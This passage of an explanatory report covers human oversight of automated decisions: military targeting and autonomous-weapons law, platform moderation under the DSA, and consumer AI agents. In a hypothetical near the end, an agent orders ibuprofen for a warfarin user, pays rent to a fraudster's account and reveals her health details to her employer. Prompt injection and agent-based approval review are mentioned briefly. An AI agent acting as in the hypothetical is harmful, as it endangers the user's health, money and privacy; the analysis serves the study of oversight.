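A second approver might not have prevented it either, because anyone who checked the target against the same database would have seen it listed as a military compound. The check had to use other evidence. NDTV reports that targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and sending mismatches to a person.

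Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not binding, and the White House dismissed it.

### The law of war and the Red Cross proposal

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army that bought a system like Maven for targeting would not have to meet the Act's human oversight requirements. The main constraint is international humanitarian law, which covers every weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions to protect civilians, and avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

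The ICRC argues that people have to make these judgements and that autonomous weapons make this hard, because the person who activates one doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when. Before launch, that person must therefore be sure that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. A warship remains a military target throughout, but a truck carrying soldiers in the morning may carry fleeing families in the afternoon. People change status even faster. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look like one about to fire it.

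The ICRC proposes a treaty with two bans on autonomous weapons. One would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, including weapons whose behaviour can change through machine learning after activation. The other would cover weapons that target people directly. All other autonomous weapons could strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, in places without civilians, and within limits on time, area and scale. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

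According to the ICRC, armies already use most autonomous weapons roughly as the proposed treaty would require, so it would change little for them now. That could change quickly, because armies are buying drones that hunt for targets. The proposal protects a soldier on foot better than a tank crew, even though the crew may also be wounded or trying to surrender when the weapon finds their vehicle.

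### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The directive does not define the phrase, as the Arms Control Association points out. A commander could argue that choosing the area and time before launch meets this requirement, so it does not guarantee that a person approves each strike.

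A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or setting requires a new review.

Under the directive, a weapon that strikes only targets an operator has selected does not need senior review. A drone sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks meets this condition, but one that searches for any tank of a certain model does not. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming weapons are also exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. According to the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*,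 the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. Two months earlier the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine foresees systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

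### Would machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait for better information before firing, and it does not act out of fear or revenge. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

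People also misread good data under stress. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed the airliner was descending to attack, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. The case is good evidence for using software to warn a crew or block a strike, but such software does not need the power to fire. A military could let software veto strikes without letting it order them, much as Canada's immigration department lets software approve some applications but not refuse them.

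Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued on grounds of dignity in 2013 that machines should not hold the power of life and death because they have neither morality nor mortality. This is in effect the argument for a right to a human decision, applied where the stakes are highest, and it would stand even if machines never made a mistake. But artillery also kills people without anyone considering them as individuals, and a civilian who survives because a machine was more accurate may care little whether a person made the decision.

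Another objection concerns responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if nobody can predict what a weapon will choose, it is unfair to blame either its programmer or its commander. The ICRC holds that whoever decides to launch the attack remains accountable. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who honestly expected a tested weapon to work may have committed no crime if it kills a family. Human approval alone does not solve this problem. People took part in the targeting at Minab, but the public still does not know who approved the school as a target.

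A more practical problem for Arkin's case is the lack of data. By the rule of three, 300 independent tests without a wrongful strike would show only that the true rate of such strikes is probably below 1%. The tests would have to include people who surrender, lie wounded or carry tools that look like weapons, and an enemy would adapt afterwards. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing against an adaptive enemy but does not require the Pentagon to publish the results. Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because both had crash rates. There is no equivalent rate for weapons that target people, and no reliable public figure for how often soldiers strike the wrong people in comparable situations.

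### The Geneva agreement

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Before the November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules.

Around 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The opponents argue that existing humanitarian law is enough, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports. China has said it supports banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal defined them so narrowly that a weapon with a working off switch would not be banned.

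On 21 November the conference agreed to start drafting an international instrument. Government experts have two years to write it and will also recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The mandate uses a weaker verb than "negotiate" because some delegations rejected that word (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, but the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

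The consensus rule still applies, so any opponent can block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere. In October, 163 states voted for a call to negotiate in a UN General Assembly committee, which suggests that supporters would have enough backing. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines outside the same convention, after talks under it had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left, citing the threat from Russia.

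## Online platforms and AI agents that act across sectors

The rules on weapons, vehicles and credit each cover something definite, such as a missile or a loan refusal, for which a ministry or regulator is responsible. Online platforms fit this approach badly because they make millions of decisions a day about every subject people discuss. AI agents fit it worse because one agent may buy medicine, pay a bill and write to an employer in the same afternoon.

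### A removed post, step by step

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted photographs showing symptoms of breast cancer. Software detected uncovered nipples and removed the post, although Instagram's rules allowed nudity to raise awareness of the disease. Instagram restored the post after the Oversight Board, which its owner, Meta, set up to review its moderation, selected the case. The Board concluded that the mistake showed a lack of proper human oversight.

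A moderator might have recognised the purpose of the photographs at once, but platforms cannot have people look at everything before it appears. TikTok reported that it removed about 189 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, or 0.7% of uploads, which implies about 300 million uploads a day. At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take more than 300,000 moderators a day. Checking only the videos that TikTok removes, about two million a day, would take roughly 2,200. A large platform could therefore employ enough people to check every removed video, but it would have to either leave threats and abuse online until someone checked them or remove videos first and check them later.

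The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, lets software remove a post without a person's approval. If software removes a French user's photographs, the platform must send her a statement of reasons that identifies the rule she supposedly broke, the facts behind the decision and how she can challenge it. The platform must also disclose whether software detected the post or made the decision.

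She then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of her complaint, and the platform may not decide it by automated means alone. Like the other rules on human review, the DSA sets no minimum time for reading a complaint. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law. If a user cannot explain what her photographs are for, the reviewer may repeat the software's mistake.

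If the platform rejects her complaint, she can take it to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and she pays little or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision, so she may still need to go to court. Small platforms are exempt from the complaint and dispute rules. Couriers suspended from delivery apps have separate rights under the Platform Work Directive.

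The platform also sends the statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. Researchers can use it to count removals by platform, reason and degree of automation. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from late 2023 and found that software detected and decided most cases, while X reported using no automation. The platforms supply this information themselves. Since the database doesn't contain the posts, researchers can't tell whether a removal was right.

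### How often platforms reverse themselves

Software detected and removed about 164 million of the 189 million videos that TikTok took down, or 87%. TikTok reinstated 7.4 million after further review, about 4% of all removals. The Commission reports a much higher reversal rate for contested decisions in the EU. In the DSA's first two years, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

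Neither figure is an error rate, for the same reason that a bank cannot measure its errors from appeals. The DSA separately requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and the largest must pay for a yearly independent audit.

The outside dispute bodies handle only a tiny fraction of users' complaints. The Commission counted just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and the bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. At the average rate of the first two years, users would have lodged about 41 million internal complaints in six months. The dispute and complaint figures cover different sets of platforms, so the comparison is rough.

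### What wrong removals do to speech

Even a successful complaint can come too late, for example if the platform doesn't restore a post calling people to a Saturday demonstration until Monday. The errors also affect some groups more than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained to detect offensive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, so people who write that way have to complain more often to be heard equally.

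Users also change what they say to avoid removal. Some write "unalive" instead of "suicide" because they believe filters target the word, whether or not the platform has such a filter. Repeated violations can lead to suspension, so people who depend on their accounts have a reason to avoid some subjects altogether. Statements of reasons and complaint procedures don't cover posts that users decide not to write.

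Leaving threats online also harms speech, since the people threatened may stop posting. Platforms therefore can't protect expression just by removing less. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruling on copyright filters, held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Software can often recognise a copy of a known film. The case for human review is stronger for a photograph of a breast, because whether it is medical information depends on the words around it.

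### Consumer agents: OpenAI's Dots

Unlike a platform's software, which acts on what other people post, a consumer AI agent acts for the person who uses it. OpenAI introduced its Dots agents in September 2026 for its more expensive plans and opened them in December to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and keeps working when the user is away. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a $300 price cut on a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's policy and requests a refund once she approves. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, though many may never use a dot.

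OpenAI limits what a dot may do when nobody has given it a task. It can read the apps the user has connected and save notes, but can't send messages, change content or control a browser. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* explains that users cannot lift these limits in their settings.

When a user assigns work to one of OpenAI's Dots, her settings, called Custom Rules, determine which actions it may take alone, which need her approval and which are forbidden. Actions that could affect her accounts or share information also go through a separate automatic check. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*, the user must always do some sensitive tasks herself, such as changing a password.

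The user must approve each purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* notes that a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on a shop's website. The article therefore recommends one rule for all spending. It also warns that telling a dot to respect privacy doesn't restrict which data it can access.

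### One afternoon, several regulators

Suppose an American gives an agent with similar powers access to her email, her bank account and an online shop. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks the agent to get something for her back pain. It orders ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin. It also sends her rent to a new bank account because an email that appeared to come from her landlord announced the change. When her manager writes to ask whether she can work on Saturday, the agent replies that she has back pain and is taking warfarin.

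| Step | Main American rules | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering ibuprofen | The FDA regulates the drug and its label, which tells people on blood thinners to ask a doctor first | Whether the agent passed on the warning |
| Paying the rent | Federal payment rules cover the transfer, and supervisors examine the bank | How the customer's own agent checks a new payee |
| Answering the manager | Disability law limits medical questions and discrimination by employers | Generally, keeping secret what a worker volunteers |

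Each organisation's records would look normal. The shop received a valid order, the bank received a correct login, and the manager received an email from the woman's address. Only the agent's log would show that it had read a pharmacy message about warfarin before ordering ibuprofen and had used the same message to answer her manager. No regulator routinely receives that log. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, could demand it in an investigation, but the woman may never find out what the agent told her manager.

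Sector rules fail to cover the agent, partly because they depend on the software's intended purpose. The FDA looks at intended use, and a company doesn't sell a general assistant as a tool for choosing medicines. The EU AI Act's high-risk list also depends largely on intended purpose. American bank supervisors' guidance on models excludes agentic AI even when the bank runs it, and here the customer runs the agent.

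In Europe, data protection law reaches further across sectors, because the provider handles personal data at all three steps. The French, British and Spanish regulators have published material on agentic AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. A data protection authority could ask why an agent gave health information to an employer. But the lost rent fits poorly within its remit, and it would have no reason to know that ibuprofen was dangerous for this user.

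### Singapore's framework

The most detailed government guidance on agents is Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is not binding. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published it in January 2026 and updated it in May, after feedback from more than 60 organisations. The update added case studies and advice on systems of several agents, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

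IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks an organisation to first assess a task's risk, including whether the agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo what it does. The organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data the task needs, and have a way to take it offline. Each agent should have a record of whom it acts for and its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent.

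People should approve high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders. They should also approve unusual actions, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Because reviewers tire, the organisation should train them, regularly audit whether their approvals are effective and add automatic monitoring. It should test agents before launch, introduce them gradually and tell users what the agents can do.

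The framework is aimed at organisations, so some of its advice is less useful for a consumer at home. One rule is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. In a company, this keeps a junior employee's agent out of the payroll system. But a consumer already has full authority over her own savings, email and prescriptions, so the rule would let her give an agent control of all of them. The provider would have to set the limits that an employer's security team would set in a company.

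### Limits, identification and logs

Like the manufacturer's purchasing agent, a consumer agent needs a cap on total spending as well as on single payments. Suppose a user lets her agent make purchases under $25 without asking, up to $150 a month. If six of her 40 monthly purchases cost more than $25, she answers at least six requests instead of 40, and she can lose at most $150 a month without being asked. Tom's Guide adds that a budget is not an instruction to buy. An agent should also treat new payees differently from familiar ones, a rule that would have interrupted the rent payment.

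If agents identified themselves, shops, banks and employers would know that they were dealing with software. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, alleging that its shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that the agent was entitled to shop wherever its user could. Both have a point, since a shop that can recognise agents can stop fraudulent ones but can also block those that compare its prices with a rival's. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address. The manager would then know that software had written a message, unless the dot sent it from the woman's own account.

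Users can see and stop a dot's tasks in its activity view. However, pausing a dot doesn't necessarily stop scheduled tasks or work it has passed to other OpenAI tools, according to Tom's Guide. Disconnecting an app doesn't erase what the dot has already retained from it, and users currently can't delete single memories. Resetting the dot erases its memories, conversations and scheduled tasks, Search Engine Journal reports. A user who resets a dot after a mistake could therefore lose her own copy of the evidence. Letting users export a log first would avoid this.

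### Confirmation and approval fatigue

Requiring approval for every action can make an agent less safe, because people tire of answering and turn the safeguard off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its default mode confined the agent to a protected area, and the user had to approve anything outside it, often a harmless network request. Frustrated users switched to a mode with no such restrictions.

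OpenAI's alternative has a second agent handle most approvals instead of the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the protected area, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user in the default mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 of those and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, and for the other three it stopped to ask the user, who is far more likely to pay attention to three questions than to 720.

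The snapshot shows how many actions the reviewing agent rejected, but not how many harmful ones it missed. If ten of the 720 actions were harmful and it caught seven, the other three would be among the 713 approvals. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer did well in tests on dangerous actions, but software reviewers can miss the same problems as the software they check. Harmful actions are also easier to catch in coding, where a program can often recognise a dangerous command, than in the rent payment, where a reviewer would have to know that the landlord's email was false.

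How well approval prompts protect users depends on whether users leave them on and how carefully they read them, so an agent that asks less often can prevent more harm. As an invented example, suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions. If they ask about everything, half the users turn the prompts off and the rest catch 30% of the harmful actions, so the prompts stop 15. If they ask only about payments to new payees, messages to outsiders and irreversible acts, the prompts might cover 70 of the 100. If nine in ten users then keep the prompts on and catch 60% of the harmful actions covered, the prompts would stop about 38.

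OpenAI has moved in this direction, saying that dots are now less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. That works for a monthly order of the same groceries but is riskier for messages, and Tom's Guide recommends telling a dot that approval of one message never covers the next. Permission could instead be specific, for example to pay a named landlord, at a set account, up to $1,900 a month until the lease ends. The fraudulent email would then have triggered a new request for permission.

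The content of an approval request matters as much as its timing. A prompt that reads "Approve $8.49 for ibuprofen?" draws the woman's attention to the price. Adding "Your pharmacy messages mention warfarin, and the label says to ask a doctor first" gives her the fact she needs. IMDA recommends short requests instead of long logs, but a short request can still omit a safety warning like this one.

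### Who pays when an agent is wrong

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general law written for consumer AI agents, so older rules decide who bears a loss. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can make a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The woman would probably have to pay for the ibuprofen. Federal law limits her losses from unauthorised bank transfers, but it normally treats a transfer as authorised if she gave her login to the person who made it and hasn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. How this applies to an AI agent is unsettled.

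Approving the rent payment can make her position worse, because the bank can then argue that she authorised it, even though the confirmation prompt gave her no reason to suspect the new account. In Britain, by contrast, payment firms have been required since October 2024 to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of her case. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the directive might help someone who suffered a bleed, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the rent. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal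 on AI liability in 2025.

Providers are better placed than users to prevent many of these losses, because they can correct a fault in every agent at once. They also know their agents' weaknesses. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* acknowledges that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address prompt injection, the kind of hidden instruction that made the manufacturer's purchasing agent overpay. But a provider can't know whether a user wanted an unusual purchase, and a provider that paid for every regretted order would attract dishonest claims. A workable division of liability would hold the user to what the confirmation showed her, and make the provider pay when the agent had evidence of danger and left it out.
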